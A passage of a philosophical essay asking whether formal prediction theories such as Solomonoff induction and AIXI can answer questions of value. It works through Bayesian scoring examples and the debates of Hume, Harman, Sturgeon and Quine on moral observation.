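# Can a Formal Theory of Prediction Answer Questions of Value?

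## What prediction theories score, and why questions of value seem to escape them

Formal theories of prediction are mathematical rules for learning from experience. Such a rule uses a record of past observations to assign probabilities to what comes next. It compares rival hypotheses and gives more weight to those that better predicted the record. The most ambitious of these theories is Solomonoff induction, which the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that could have produced the record, and shorter programs get more weight. Admirers consider it a rigorous answer to the problem of induction, the problem of what justifies drawing conclusions about the future from the past.

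Normative questions ask what one ought to do, believe or value, rather than what is the case. Examples are whether a government ought to weigh the interests of people not yet born as heavily as those of its living citizens, and whether a large, fairly happy population is better than a small, very happy one. Two people can agree on every past and future observation and still answer such questions differently, and a rule that ranks hypotheses by their predictions has no obvious way to favour either person's answer. The *normativity gap* is the claim that a theory which scores hypotheses only by their predictions cannot decide between answers to normative questions. How strong this claim is depends on exactly what such a theory scores.

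### Scoring a string of four digits

Every hypothesis has a *prior*, the probability assigned to it before any evidence comes in, and a *likelihood*, the probability it gives to the observed evidence. Bayes' rule uses only these two quantities. It multiplies each prior by its likelihood, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For any pair of hypotheses, the new odds are the old odds times the ratio of the likelihoods.

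In *Solomonoff Induction*, the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg (2026) describes the problem in its simplest form. A sequence of 0s and 1s arrives one digit at a time, and before each digit the predictor has to give probabilities for the two possibilities. This is less restrictive than it looks, since one can code most observations as strings of digits. Many Bayesians hold that rationality places no constraint on where the priors come from, but Solomonoff proposes a specific way to set them. He starts with a reference machine, a computer that can run any program that any other computer can run, and gives each program a weight of 2 to the minus its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. This weight is the chance of spelling out the program by choosing the machine's input with fair coin flips.

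Suppose the digits so far are 0101, and consider four hypotheses, with program lengths invented for the purpose.

| Hypothesis | Length (bits) | Prior weight | Probability of 0101 | Weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for ever | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| A fair coin | 4 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/256 |
| 01 repeated for ever | 5 | 1/32 | 1 | 1/32 |
| 0101, then 1 for ever | 9 | 1/512 | 1 | 1/512 |

The shortest program started with the most weight, but the second digit ruled it out. After rescaling, the repeating pattern has about 84 per cent of the probability, the coin 11 per cent and the odd program at the bottom 5 per cent. Averaging their predictions, weighted by these probabilities, gives about an 89 per cent chance that the fifth digit is 0.

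The same calculation is convenient to do in bits. Each hypothesis's score is its length plus its *log loss*, which is the sum, over the digits that arrived, of minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave each one. The repeating pattern has length 5 and no log loss, so it scores 5. The coin has length 4 and a log loss of 4, so it scores 8. The program at the bottom has length 9 and no log loss, so it scores 9. Each bit of difference doubles the odds in favor of the lower score, so the repeating pattern is 8 times as probable as the coin and 16 times as probable as the program at the bottom.

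Solomonoff's actual method mixes infinitely many programs, and its appeal comes from two provable results. On any sequence, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of any program in the pool by at most that program's length in bits. If some program in the pool generates the digits, the mixture's forecasts converge, with probability 1, to the true probabilities.

No computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. Given any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by always choosing a next digit to which the predictor gave a probability of one half or less. The sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it. So Solomonoff induction is an ideal that real computers can at best approximate, and Sterkenburg doubts that it amounts to a universal method. That dispute doesn't need settling here, because the problem with value would remain even for someone who could run the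 ideal method.

### The argument in steps

Put as a numbered argument, the normativity gap runs like this.

1. A prediction theory ranks hypotheses by two quantities: the prior weight of each, and the probability that each gave to the observations.
2. If two hypotheses give every possible observation the same probability, no observation changes the odds between them.
3. Two answers to a normative question, each attached to the same account of the world, give every possible observation the same probability.
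4. So no observation changes the odds between the two answers, and only their prior weights can separate them.
5. Prior weights depend on the choice of reference machine, and the theory contains no ground for choosing one machine over another.
6. So the theory cannot decide between the two answers.

Step 1 is a definition and step 2 is arithmetic. Anyone who wants to resist has to go after step 3 or step 5.

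Suppose a world model, a program that predicts every observation anyone will ever make, is 100 bits long. A real one would be far longer, but its length doesn't affect the odds calculated here. The model covers human psychology, so it predicts what people do and what they think about morality. We can attach either of two theories of value to it. On the first, which takes 10 bits, only total welfare matters. On the second, which takes 14 bits, welfare matters more the worse off the person who receives it. The pairs are 110 and 114 bits long, so their weights are 2⁻¹¹⁰ and 2⁻¹¹⁴, and the odds are 2⁴, or 16 to 1, in favour of total welfare.

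Each pair gives every observation the same probability that the world model gives it, so the likelihood ratio is always 1 and the odds stay at 16 to 1 however many observations come in. In the string example, the repeating pattern also led a rival by 16 to 1, but the fifth digit would have changed those odds. A 1 would have eliminated the pattern's lead, and a 0 would have ruled out the rival. No observation can separate the theories of value in this way.

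The odds of 16 to 1, or roughly 94 per cent for total welfare, depend on the machine used to measure the theories' lengths. On another machine, the weighted sum that favours the worse off might be a basic instruction, while a programmer would have to spell out the plain sum. The second theory may then be 4 bits shorter, which would make the odds 16 to 1 in its favour. No observation will ever lead the users of the two machines to agree.

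Defenders of Solomonoff induction have a standard reply to worries about the reference machine. Any universal machine can imitate any other by using a translating program of fixed length, so switching machines changes program lengths by no more than a constant, and the evidence eventually outweighs that constant. This is a good reply for prediction, though it has limits. Sterkenburg points out that for a given sequence, a suitable choice of two machines can make the difference in complexity as large as one likes, and that two universal predictors need not agree in the long run on every sequence. The reply fails for theories of value, because there is no evidence to outweigh the constant. The choice of machine then determines the answer, and begins to look like a value judgement itself.

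According to Sterkenburg, the proofs that the mixture predicts well require only that every program in the pool have some positive weight. The exact weights therefore hardly matter for prediction in the long run. Preferring short programs is a common way to assign the weights, but it is unclear what this adds. Long programs must on the whole have very little weight anyway, because at most a thousand programs can have a probability of one in a thousand or more. But this does not determine the relative weights of a 10-bit theory and a 14-bit one, and in the welfare example the answer depends entirely on the exact weights.

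Strictly, a hypothesis in this framework is an assignment of probabilities to strings of digits, and the two pairs in the example make exactly the same assignment. Under the theory, they are therefore one hypothesis written down twice, with some unused text at the end. If the bare world model, with no theory of value attached, is also a candidate, then at 100 bits it is 1,024 times as probable as the first pair and 16,384 times as probable as the second. That would be the right result in physics, where a scientist loses nothing by dropping the part of a theory that doesn't contribute to its predictions. Someone who has to choose between two policies can't drop the theory of value without loss, because the bare world model forecasts the effects of each policy but gives no reason to pick either.

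### Where AIXI gets its reward

AIXI, the ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter constructed by adding action to Solomonoff induction, has to choose what to do. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) describes a repeating cycle in which AIXI acts and the environment then returns an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. Every program that might be the environment has a weight of 2 to the minus its length. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), AIXI learns by discarding programs that conflict with the history so far, and it chooses the action with the highest expected total future reward.

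In AIXI, induction makes the forecasts, and whoever or whatever sets up the environment supplies the reward. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) derives the best policy on a stated condition, "Given a definition of reward".

AIXI learns only to predict its rewards, even in presentations where it seems to learn what is valuable. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for example, it starts with a prior over reward functions that favors simpler ones, and updates it. Suppose two rooms each contain a lamp and a copy of AIXI. In the first, an engineer has set the reward to 1 when the lamp is on and 0 when it is off. In the second, the rewards are reversed. Each copy soon learns its rule and collects its reward. It can now predict the next reward, and the next cycle can confirm or refute that prediction like any other. But neither copy has learned whether the lamp ought to be on, a question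 left to the engineer.

Replacing the reward signal with something richer still doesn't determine what an agent should value. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to a broad class of utility functions, which score the agent's history, and defines the best policy for each. The mathematics works for any function in the class but doesn't determine which to use. The paper also discusses a conjecture by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, that everything people mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximising the expected sum of some reward signal. If Sutton is right, an answer to a question of value would take the form of a reward signal, but someone would still have to choose the signal.

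Some programs stop producing output partway, so in Solomonoff's mixture the probabilities of the possible next digits can add up to less than 1. Researchers have interpreted the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying, and death as a state in which the reward is zero from then on. An agent whose rewards are all negative while it is alive then does best to seek death. If 1 is added to each of those rewards, so that they range from 0 to 1 instead of −1 to 0, the agent's best policy no longer includes getting itself killed, although its other forecasts stay the same. The two scales differ in how living compares with being dead, and nothing the agent observes determines which one to use.

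### Hume's gap is a different one

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume complained that moral writers move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining how the second could follow from the first. He thought that attention to this point would "subvert all the vulgar systems of morality". Philosophy Now's *Hume on Is and Ought* quotes that line along with the slogan philosophers have made of the passage, "No-Ought-From-Is". The normativity gap resembles Hume's gap between is and ought, and people confuse the two, but they are claims about different kinds of inference.

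Charles Pigden, in *On the Triviality of Hume's Law*, reads Hume's claim as one about deduction, that in logic you can't get out what you haven't put in. Even that claim needs care, because in 1960 the New Zealand logician Arthur Prior noticed that "Tea-drinking is common in England" validly implies "Tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot." Denying that this conclusion is a moral claim doesn't help, as Magnus and Mandle (2014) show in *What kind of is-ought gap is there*. If it is non-moral, then adding the premise that tea-drinking is not common in England gives two non-moral premises, which together imply that all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

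Pigden repairs the law by observing that the "ought" in Prior's conclusion makes no difference to the argument's validity. "Either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders are hedgehogs" follows from the same premise just as well. The repaired law is that an argument's validity can depend on an "ought" in its conclusion only if the word also occurs in the premises. The second argument is not a counterexample to this law, since its first premise contains an "ought".

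None of this applies to induction, which is allowed to go beyond its premises. Quintelier and Zijlstra (2014), in *How (not) to argue about is/ought inferences in the cognitive sciences*, give the example of a thing that looks red. That it looks red does not entail that it is red, but the inference is still a good one, and we withdraw it if we learn that a red lamp is shining on the thing. They think psychologists who move from how people reason to how people ought to reason are mostly making revisable inferences of this kind, so Hume's objection does not apply to them. Hume similarly objected to induction on the grounds that facts about the past do not entail facts about the future. Magnus and Mandle argue that scientists are right to infer the future from the past, as they do every day, and that perhaps the barrier between is and ought is no worse.

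The trouble with the parallel is how induction gets from past to future. Today's evidence can support a hypothesis about tomorrow because the program that generates tomorrow's digit also generated yesterday's. "01 repeated for ever" is a claim about the whole infinite string, so the first four digits could have refuted it. Magnus and Mandle also point to electrons, which scientists accept although nobody sees them directly. But electrons too change the probability of things people do see. If step 3 of the argument is right, the theory that only total welfare matters has no such record of predictions and never will. So the normativity gap remains, despite the point that defeats Hume's law as an objection to induction.

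One way for observations to bear on value in Solomonoff's framework is through a *bridge principle* in the prior. Quintelier and Zijlstra use this term for a premise that connects facts to oughts. Suppose there are two world models of 100 bits each, and the first contains a variable for pleasure while the second contains one for social rank. A theory of value that refers to pleasure might take 10 more bits to write down given the first model and 14 given the second. For a theory that refers to rank, these lengths are reversed. The two theories of value start with equal weight, since each has one shorter pairing and one longer one. If the evidence then rules out the second world model, the remaining pairs are 110 bits for pleasure and 114 bits for rank, so pleasure is favored 16 to 1.

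Observation has changed the odds between two theories of value, so step 4 holds only for one world model at a time. But this change depended on the lengths, which encode the assumption that if the world has pleasure in it, pleasure is probably what matters. On a machine with different shorthand, the same evidence would have favoured rank, or neither theory. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin insisted that such arguments always contain a hidden value judgement, and here that judgement can be located in the 4 bits.

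Magnus and Mandle would reply that science also depends on background assumptions. Chemists infer the melting point of bismuth in general from one laboratory sample, but would never do the same with wax, because they rely on the background fact that bismuth is an element and wax a variable mixture. One can write that fact down as a premise or build it into a rule of inference, and Magnus and Mandle regard the choice as practical, in ethics as much as in chemistry. They seem right about that. But a chemist who doubts that bismuth is uniform can melt more of it, and nobody has yet described a comparable experiment on whether pleasure matters that doesn't assume the answer.

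### Formalisms for science, for mathematics and for philosophy

The best-known version of the argument based on formalisms comes from Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about decision theory and the nature of philosophy. Dai compares philosophy with natural science, which has Solomonoff induction, and with mathematics, which has axiomatic set theory, a short list of assumptions from which mathematicians can in principle derive nearly all their results. Dai grants that both formalisms are far from ideal, but argues that each gives explicit rules for what counts as doing well in its subject and that philosophy has nothing remotely like them. Dai's 2019 essay *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* adds that a proof can settle an argument in mathematics, whereas in philosophy no fixed number of rounds of objection and reply may be enough.

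Dai's earlier essay *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010) brings the point closer to prediction by considering an agent that reasons with the universal prior (the weights of 2 to the minus length) and maximises expected utility. Dai suspects that the universal prior is mistaken or incomplete, and observes that such an agent could never find this out, because it evaluates all evidence using that prior. Whether the prior is right is a question about what one ought to believe, and no digit in the sequence bears on it. Dai treats rationality and morality as "ought" questions, but remarks that answers about rationality seem to depend less on the peculiarities of human minds.

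This comparison supports the normativity gap less than it may seem to. Nobody has yet produced a formalism for philosophy, but probability theory was once missing too, and Dai's own example of philosophical progress is the development from having no concept of probability to Bayesian updating and the universal prior. Dai's claim is also broader than the gap, since it covers all of philosophy, and not everyone accepts it. The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that philosophy differs from the established sciences no more than they differ from one another. The numbered argument is narrower and, within its scope, stronger. It gives a reason why no improvement to this particular formalism, which works by prediction, will let it answer questions of value.

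*Reflective Equilibria and the Hunt for a Formalized Pragmatism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reaches a similar point by way of forecasting. Research on forecasting has made experts accountable for their predictions and identified people who reliably do better than the average expert. The post considers a normative equivalent, but forecasts can be graded by whether an event happens, while normative questions have no observable "ground truth". In the post's example, a bad model of a pendulum yields bad predictions, but it is unclear what it would mean for a normative theory to be wrong. The post proposes treating people's intuitions as data and adjusting confidence in moral theories accordingly, with higher starting confidence in theories that are easier to state. This challenges step 3 of the numbered argument by giving theories of value something to predict. The strength of the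 challenge depends on why anyone should expect the intuitions to track what is right.

### What the argument leaves open

Someone who accepts all six steps can still believe that there are moral truths, because the argument concerns only a method of finding out whether normative claims are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normativity in Metaethics* lists whether any normative claims are true, and whether they are true independently of what anyone thinks or feels, alongside the question of how the normative differs from everything else. A moral realist, who thinks that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, can conclude that prediction is the wrong way to detect them. Someone who thinks there are no such truths will find the result unsurprising. The argument gives neither of them a reason to change sides. Pigden makes a similar point about Hume's law. Logic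 alone won't take you from premises that don't mention hedgehogs to conclusions about hedgehogs, yet nobody infers that hedgehogs are metaphysically peculiar.

Facts still matter to moral decisions despite this gap. People who share an aim often disagree about what will achieve it, and a good predictor would settle many of those disagreements. It would also forecast moral opinion, as it would anything else people say and do. An ideal predictor could foresee exactly which theory of value most philosophers will hold in a century and which arguments will persuade them, but its forecasts would not include whether those philosophers will be correct.

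The remaining way out is to define value in terms of something observable, as Hume himself did. He defines a virtue as whatever quality of mind gives a spectator "the pleasing sentiment of approbation". Pigden notes that this definition makes the rest a plain matter of fact, since we can observe which qualities people approve of. Step 3 then fails, because two theories of virtue make different predictions about spectators. But this way out depends on accepting the definition, and a person who thinks that spectators sometimes approve of the wrong things will reject it without disputing any observation.

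## Harman's burning cat and the physicist's proton

Step 3 of the argument, that rival answers to a normative question give every observation the same probability, seems to leave out the fact that people sometimes see that an act is wrong without reasoning about it. If that counts as an observation, theories of value have something to predict. In *Ethics and observation*, the opening chapter of *The Nature of Morality* (1977), the American philosopher Gilbert Harman accepted that there are moral observations but argued that they are evidence only about the person who makes them.

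### Testing a principle in a hospital

Harman begins with the principle that anyone who can save either five people or one should always save the five. Suppose six accident victims arrive in an emergency room. The doctor can just barely save the most badly injured by letting the others die, or save the other five by ignoring that one. Saving the five seems right, so the case seems to confirm the principle.

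Now suppose the doctor has five patients who each need a different organ. A healthy person whose tissue suits all five is in Room 306 for routine tests. Cutting this person up would again leave five alive and one dead, so by the principle the doctor should do it. Harman takes it as plain that the doctor must not, so the principle has failed a test.

But this test took place entirely in the imagination, by comparing a principle with people's feelings about invented cases. Physicists also do thought experiments, relying on a sense they have acquired from long familiarity with current theory, but they can run real experiments too. Harman asks whether anyone can do that with a moral principle, and offers a famous case. You round a corner and see some children pour petrol on a cat and set it alight. You can see that this is wrong without having to work it out.

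Harman argues that no observation is free of theory. He therefore rejects the objection that seeing the burning as wrong isn't real observation because it depends on a certain moral upbringing. Even to see children burning a cat, you have to know about children, cats, petrol and fire, and the concept of a child makes sense only as part of a scheme of life stages. If an observation is any opinion that comes directly from perception, then "that's wrong" qualifies as well as "that's a cat". A moral observation can also conflict with a principle you hold, and you then have to give up one or the other, just as scientists do when a reading conflicts with a theory.

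### The judging and what is judged

Harman thinks the difference lies in what we must assume to explain why someone made the observation. A physicist sees a trail in a cloud chamber, a vessel of vapour in which charged particles leave visible trails, and thinks, "There goes a proton." This thought supports the physicist's theory only if the best explanation of it includes a proton. If training and expectation could explain the thought equally well without a proton, it would not be evidence of one.

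We need to mention the children, the petrol, the fire and your moral sensibility to explain why you think burning the cat was wrong. Harman sees no reason to add that the act really was wrong, because your upbringing would have led you to think so either way.

The word "observation" can mean what you judge, that burning the cat is wrong, or the event of your judging it. *The Explanatory Argument for Nihilism* (2022), a Harvard University lecture handout, calls these the "observed" and the "observing". A principle such as "causing unnecessary suffering is wrong" helps explain the observed, because it gives a reason why the act is wrong, but it doesn't help explain the observing, the fact that a certain thought occurred to you on a certain street corner. In physics, the theory explains the proton, the proton explains the trail, and the trail explains the physicist's thought. In ethics, the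 principle explains why the act is wrong, but the act's wrongness doesn't explain your thought.

Harman considers a case in which the children burn the cat precisely because it is wrong. The wrongness then seems to cause the act, which causes your thought that it is wrong. Harman replies that the children act on their belief that it is wrong, whether or not that belief is true. He does not require every claim to be tested directly. No signal comes out of a black hole, but other observations bear indirectly on theories about black holes. Mathematics also has indirect support because physicists rely on it to explain what they observe, but Harman can find no moral principle that helps explain observations in this way. The American philosopher W. V. Quine made a similar complaint about ethics.

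Solomonoff induction has to use the act of observing as its evidence. Its data are digits that record events, which may include a certain person thinking "that's wrong" at a certain time, but no digit records whether the thought was correct.

### The same point in probabilities

Harman writes about explanation, but his argument also applies to likelihoods. Your judgement is evidence that the act is wrong only if you are more likely to make it when the act is wrong than when it is not. On Harman's account the two probabilities are equal, because your moral sensibility and the sight of the burning cat together determine your reaction.

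Yeo's *A Bayesian Analysis of Debunking Arguments in Ethics* gives numbers that show how Harman's argument would affect the evidence from a moral intuition. Suppose you consider a moral claim as likely to be true as false, and you think you would have the intuition that it is true with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.1 if it is false. Having the intuition should then raise your confidence from 0.5 to 0.9. If Harman is right, the second probability should also be 0.9, so your confidence stays at 0.5. If the second probability is 0.6, your confidence rises only to 0.6.

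Yeo applies the model to arguments that cast doubt on moral beliefs by explaining where they came from, for instance evolution. Yeo points out that these arguments should lower people's confidence in those beliefs only if they had counted their intuitions as evidence, and by an amount that depends on the likelihoods.

The likelihood version is slightly more generous to moral claims than Harman's own, because one thing can be evidence for another without being explained by it. Schechter, in *Explanatory Challenges in Metaethics*, points out that you can know a pot of water on a lit stove will boil, although its future boiling doesn't explain your present belief. McGrath (2021), in *Moral Confirmation vs. Moral Explanation*, argues that once we drop Harman's assumption that confirmation is explanation in reverse, observation can confirm moral claims even if moral facts cause nothing.

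This is true of particular acts, and Harman agrees. If you already accept that causing unnecessary suffering is wrong, then seeing the children with the petrol is good evidence that they are doing something wrong. But the sight of the children, or your reaction to it, supports the principle itself only if it would be more likely if the principle were true than if it were false. Dropping the demand for explanation doesn't by itself create that difference in likelihood.

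### Sturgeon's reply

The philosopher Nicholas Sturgeon answered Harman in *Moral explanations* (1985) by questioning what it means to suppose that burning the cat was not wrong. He also argued that Harman's challenge would fail if moral facts helped to explain anything non-moral, even if no one had made a moral observation of it.

Sturgeon proposes a test for whether an assumption is completely irrelevant to explaining some fact. If it is, then even if the assumption had been false, the fact would still have been so and we could have explained it just as well. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* (2009), he assumes for the sake of argument that there are moral facts and asks whether any of them pass the test.

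Hitler's moral depravity seems to help explain both what he did and what people believe about him. Sturgeon argues that without it, Hitler would never have ordered the Holocaust, and people today would not think of him as depraved. Slavery is another example. It is an ancient institution, but it met with vigorous and fairly widespread moral opposition only in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, mainly in Britain, France and the French- and English-speaking parts of North America. In Pomona College's *Reply to Harman* (2022), Sturgeon explains this opposition by arguing that slavery in North America was much worse than the earlier forms in Latin America, and that the opposition would have grown more slowly had it been less bad.

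The burning cat passes the test too. Two acts can't differ in being right or wrong unless they also differ in some other respect, so for the children's act not to have been wrong, they would have had to do something else, such as stroke the cat. You would not then have thought "that's wrong", so your judgement does depend on whether the act was wrong. Sturgeon adds that your judgement need not have depended on this. An observer who hates children and condemns whatever they enjoy would have condemned the stroking as well, so the wrongness of the act plays no part in explaining that observer's judgement.

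Harman might reply that this changes the wrong thing. He was asking whether you would still have condemned the act if the children had done exactly the same thing and it had not been wrong. Sturgeon grants that you probably would have. But supposing this means supposing that your whole moral outlook is badly mistaken, and a physicist with a badly mistaken theory would be no better off. If trails like that one had nothing to do with protons, the physicist would still have looked at the trail and thought "proton".

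| Supposition | What else is different | Does the observer still make the judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| The act was not wrong, and the children may have done something else | They were stroking the cat | No |
| The act was not wrong, but the children did exactly the same thing | Nothing anyone could see | Yes |
| There was no proton, and the chamber may have looked different | There was no trail | No |
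| There was no proton, but the trail was exactly the same | Something else made the trail | Yes |

Sturgeon concludes that moral facts and protons either both pass the test or both fail it, so Harman has found no special problem for ethics. This seems like a good reply to the chapter as Harman wrote it. When Harman imagined the proton absent, he let what was in the chamber change, but when he imagined the wrongness absent, he kept what was happening to the cat the same. Field (2010), in *Can Program Explanation Confer Ontological Rights*, nevertheless judges that Harman wins the exchange.

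Even so, Sturgeon's reply does not refute step 3. When Sturgeon imagines the children stroking the cat, the facts change but the theory of value doesn't. Gratuitous cruelty is still wrong, and stroking a cat isn't cruel. Step 3 compares two theories of value given the same facts. Someone who thinks cruelty to animals is permissible can agree that you would not have objected to the stroking, and that your reactions reliably indicate whether an animal is suffering. The only remaining disagreement is over whether cruelty is wrong, and your reactions are equally probable on either answer. In the Hitler case, Sturgeon acknowledges relying on a moral background assumption, that nobody would order the killing of millions without being depraved. Hardly anyone would dispute this, but it is a value judgement that comes from Sturgeon rather than from the evidence.

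Sturgeon's point is that physics also has background assumptions. But the second and fourth rows of the table show a difference between the two cases. Someone who denies that a proton made the trail has to say what did. Rival accounts of the trail will usually predict different observations, such as how far the next trail bends when a magnet stands beside the chamber. Someone who denies that burning the cat was wrong has no missing cause to supply.

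The difference shows up in the scoring from the first section. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a world model containing protons takes 100 bits and predicts every trail with certainty, while a model without them takes 95 bits but gives each trail that appears a probability of only 1/8. Including protons adds 5 bits to the model and removes 3 bits of log loss per trail. After ten trails the scores are 100 and 125, and the odds in favour of protons are about 34 million to 1. Adding a theory of value lengthens the model without reducing log loss, so the odds against the longer version never change. Sturgeon could still point to a rival theory in which there are no protons but everything behaves exactly as if there were. No observation can refute that theory, so physics does fail the same test here, though physicists can safely ignore such a rival.

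### Do moral facts earn their keep?

According to Schechter, the principle behind Harman's challenge is roughly that we lose our justification for believing in a kind of property if we have good reason to think it plays no part in the best explanation of our evidence. The principle makes an exception for anything that is itself part of the evidence, so it doesn't threaten someone who counts the wrongness of the act among the things directly given to them. Everyone else has to show that moral facts play a part in the best explanation, and Schechter argues that examples like Sturgeon's are not enough. Hitler's racism, paranoia and megalomania led to his orders, and if these traits explain the orders as well as depravity does, then the explanation without depravity is simpler and therefore better.

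The philosophers who defend Sturgeon's side, the *Cornell realists*, answer that this standard would rule out too much. If an act's rudeness explains nothing beyond what the gestures and words already explain, then by the same reasoning a person's beliefs explain nothing beyond the state of their brain, and DNA explains nothing beyond its particles. Scientists keep beliefs and DNA in their explanations because these capture patterns that a list of particles would miss. Cornell realists hold that moral properties do the same. They say, for example, that honesty engenders trust and that racial oppression caused protest and political instability in apartheid South Africa. In Solomonoff's terms, they are claiming that a model with moral vocabulary can be shorter overall, because the vocabulary compresses the description of what people do.

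Cline (2015), in *Moral Explanations, Thick and Thin*, accepts that honesty and oppression explain these things but denies that the explanations are moral. Words such as "honest", "cruel" and "oppressive" are *thick*, meaning that they describe and also seem to evaluate. "Good" and "wrong" are *thin* and only evaluate. Cline relies on Pekka Väyrynen's theory that even thick words have purely descriptive meanings, and that the praise or blame comes from attitudes speakers happen to share. If someone calls Madonna's stage show lewd and a friend replies that it isn't, the friend is denying that the show is sexually explicit enough to count as lewd, not that such displays are bad. Likewise, if Jim Morrison's lewd behaviour at a 1969 Miami concert led to his arrest, that is true whether or not lewdness is bad.

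That leaves the thin words, and Cline argues that they explain very little. "Mother Teresa's goodness won her a Nobel Prize" is a worse explanation than "Mother Teresa's selfless charity won her a Nobel Prize", since there are many ways of being good and the committee looks for only a few of them. Sturgeon's example is Midshipman Woodworth, who was supposed to lead the rescue of the Donner Party, trapped in the Sierra Nevada, but spent the time arranging his own comforts. Sturgeon explains this by saying that Woodworth was "no damned good". From that alone, Cline says, you might guess that he was a bank robber, whereas from "cowardly and selfish" you could tell what he was likely to do.

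This seems the most damaging criticism of Sturgeon, because it concedes so much. It also fits the scoring exactly, since "selfless charity" makes the prize more probable and adding "which is good" doesn't change the probability. Cline assumes Väyrynen's theory without fully defending it and calls it controversial, so a Cornell realist can still dispute what "honest" means. But even on a rival theory of meaning, the realist would have to show that the word's evaluative content improves the predictions beyond what its descriptive content does.

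Zhong (2010), in *A Non-Reductive Naturalist Approach to Moral Explanation*, tries to show that moral properties have a distinctive explanatory role. Zhong defines each moral property by its place in a network of causes and effects, much as some philosophers define pain by what causes it and what it makes people do. The network includes other moral properties, so the definition doesn't reduce to psychology or biology. We are supposed to discover the network through empirical investigation. Such investigation could show which traits and institutions have which effects, but we would still need some way to tell which of the properties we found should be called "goodness".

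### If Harman is right

If moral facts help to explain nothing we observe, one might conclude that we have no evidence for them and that there are none. Harman takes this conclusion, *nihilism*, seriously and distinguishes two forms. Extreme nihilism treats morality as an illusion that we ought to abandon, as an atheist abandons religion. It implies that slavery was not unjust, which is hard to accept, though Harman notes that people once found it hard to believe that the earth is round. Moderate nihilism keeps moral talk but denies that its purpose is to describe anything. On this view, "That's wrong" expresses disapproval or gives a kind of command, so objecting that it explains no observations would be like objecting that "Alas!" or "Close the door!" explains none. Moderate nihilism is easier to accept, but it still conflicts with ordinary speech, in which people answer a moral judgement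 with "That's true!" and claim to know that they should keep a promise.

Harman doesn't think nihilism follows automatically. Facts about the average American don't explain our observations of any particular American, yet we have plenty of evidence for them because we can define them precisely in terms of facts about individuals. Colour offers another model. Physicists and physiologists may one day explain all colour vision by surfaces, light and nerves without mentioning colours. We would still say that a thing looks green because it is yellow and the light is blue, since the longer explanation would be too unwieldy to use. Moral facts might be constructed from ordinary facts in a similar way, in which case evidence about the ordinary facts would also be evidence about the moral ones.

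This works well for some evaluations. A good knife cuts well, a good heart pumps without faltering, and a thief ought to wear gloves. These are matters of fact once we know the relevant function or interest. When interests conflict, we can often settle the evaluation by saying which ones count. For example, a heavy, waterproof watch is better for deep-sea diving and a light, delicate one is better for a party. The doctor can't do this in the case of Room 306, because the five patients and the organs' owner all have an interest in the organs, and which interests should prevail is the moral question itself. Harman thinks a construction from interests may still exist, but that nobody can specify it except vaguely. Moral facts therefore lack the precise definition that lets us accept facts about the average American. In Harman's view, they also lack the practical usefulness in explanation that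 lets us accept facts about colours. Harman concludes that ethics remains problematic.

Harman rejects a popular argument that no such reduction could ever succeed. The argument is that, whatever natural feature someone proposes, one can still sensibly ask whether an act with that feature ought to be done, whereas nobody can sensibly ask whether what ought to be done ought to be done. Harman answers that a person ignorant of chemistry can sensibly ask whether water is H₂O, even though it is. Reduction may therefore still be possible, and Cline notes that Harman goes on to defend a reductive theory of his own, along with a form of moral relativism. A successful reduction would also close the normativity gap, since observation could then identify the right act. But chemists had samples of water to analyse before they knew what it was made of. The corresponding samples in ethics are acts that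 people already judge right or wrong, so any doubts about those judgements also apply to the reduction.

Schechter describes another response, by the philosopher David Enoch, who argues that we may believe in whatever is indispensable for explaining the world, and equally in whatever is indispensable for deciding what to do. Someone torn between two courses of action has to assume that there is an answer to which one they should take. If Enoch is right, we can be justified in believing in normative facts even if they don't explain anything. But assuming that there is an answer doesn't favour either course, so the person still needs some other way to choose.

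Harman also imagines a theorist who finds our moral vocabulary hopelessly confused and gives "ought" a new meaning. When this theorist says that someone ought to do something, it means only that doing it satisfies more interests than any alternative. Observation can then answer every moral question, at least in principle. Under this definition, the doctor ought to cut up the patient in Room 306. Harman warns that the theorist may slip back into the ordinary sense of "ought", and recommends dropping the word and speaking only of what satisfies the most interests. But he says the theorist would then have given up morality as ordinarily understood and become an extreme nihilist after all.

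## Quine and White on whether moral feelings can test moral beliefs

Harman asked whether moral facts help to explain what people observe. A year after Harman's chapter appeared, W. V. Quine published a different complaint about ethics: people who doubt a moral belief can check it only against their other moral beliefs. Morton White, for a time Quine's colleague at Harvard, thought they could also check it against their moral feelings, because a feeling can clash with a belief much as an odd reading on an instrument can. If White was right, theories of value can be tested against moral feelings, which undermines step 3 of the argument.

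### Quine's charge

Quine's *On the Nature of Moral Values* (1978), his only essay devoted to ethics, opens with a dog that takes no notice of a turnip behind a tree, either because it doesn't know the turnip is there or because it doesn't want one. Motivation has these two parts, belief and valuation, and as Alican (2021) explains in *Quine on Ethics*, Quine thinks that learning shapes both. Beliefs improve by trial and error, because people adjust their expectations when a prediction fails. Values can change by transfer, when people come to value for its own sake something they first valued as a means, but this process has no equivalent of a failed prediction. For example, someone who starts saving for security may end up loving thrift.

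Quine's charge that ethics suffers from "methodological infirmity" compared with science relies on the same contrast. We can observe the acts a moral code covers, but we judge them "only by our moral standards themselves", whereas we can check a prediction against what happens. A dry day shows that a forecast of rain was wrong, but when somebody lies, the liar is at fault and the rule against lying still stands.

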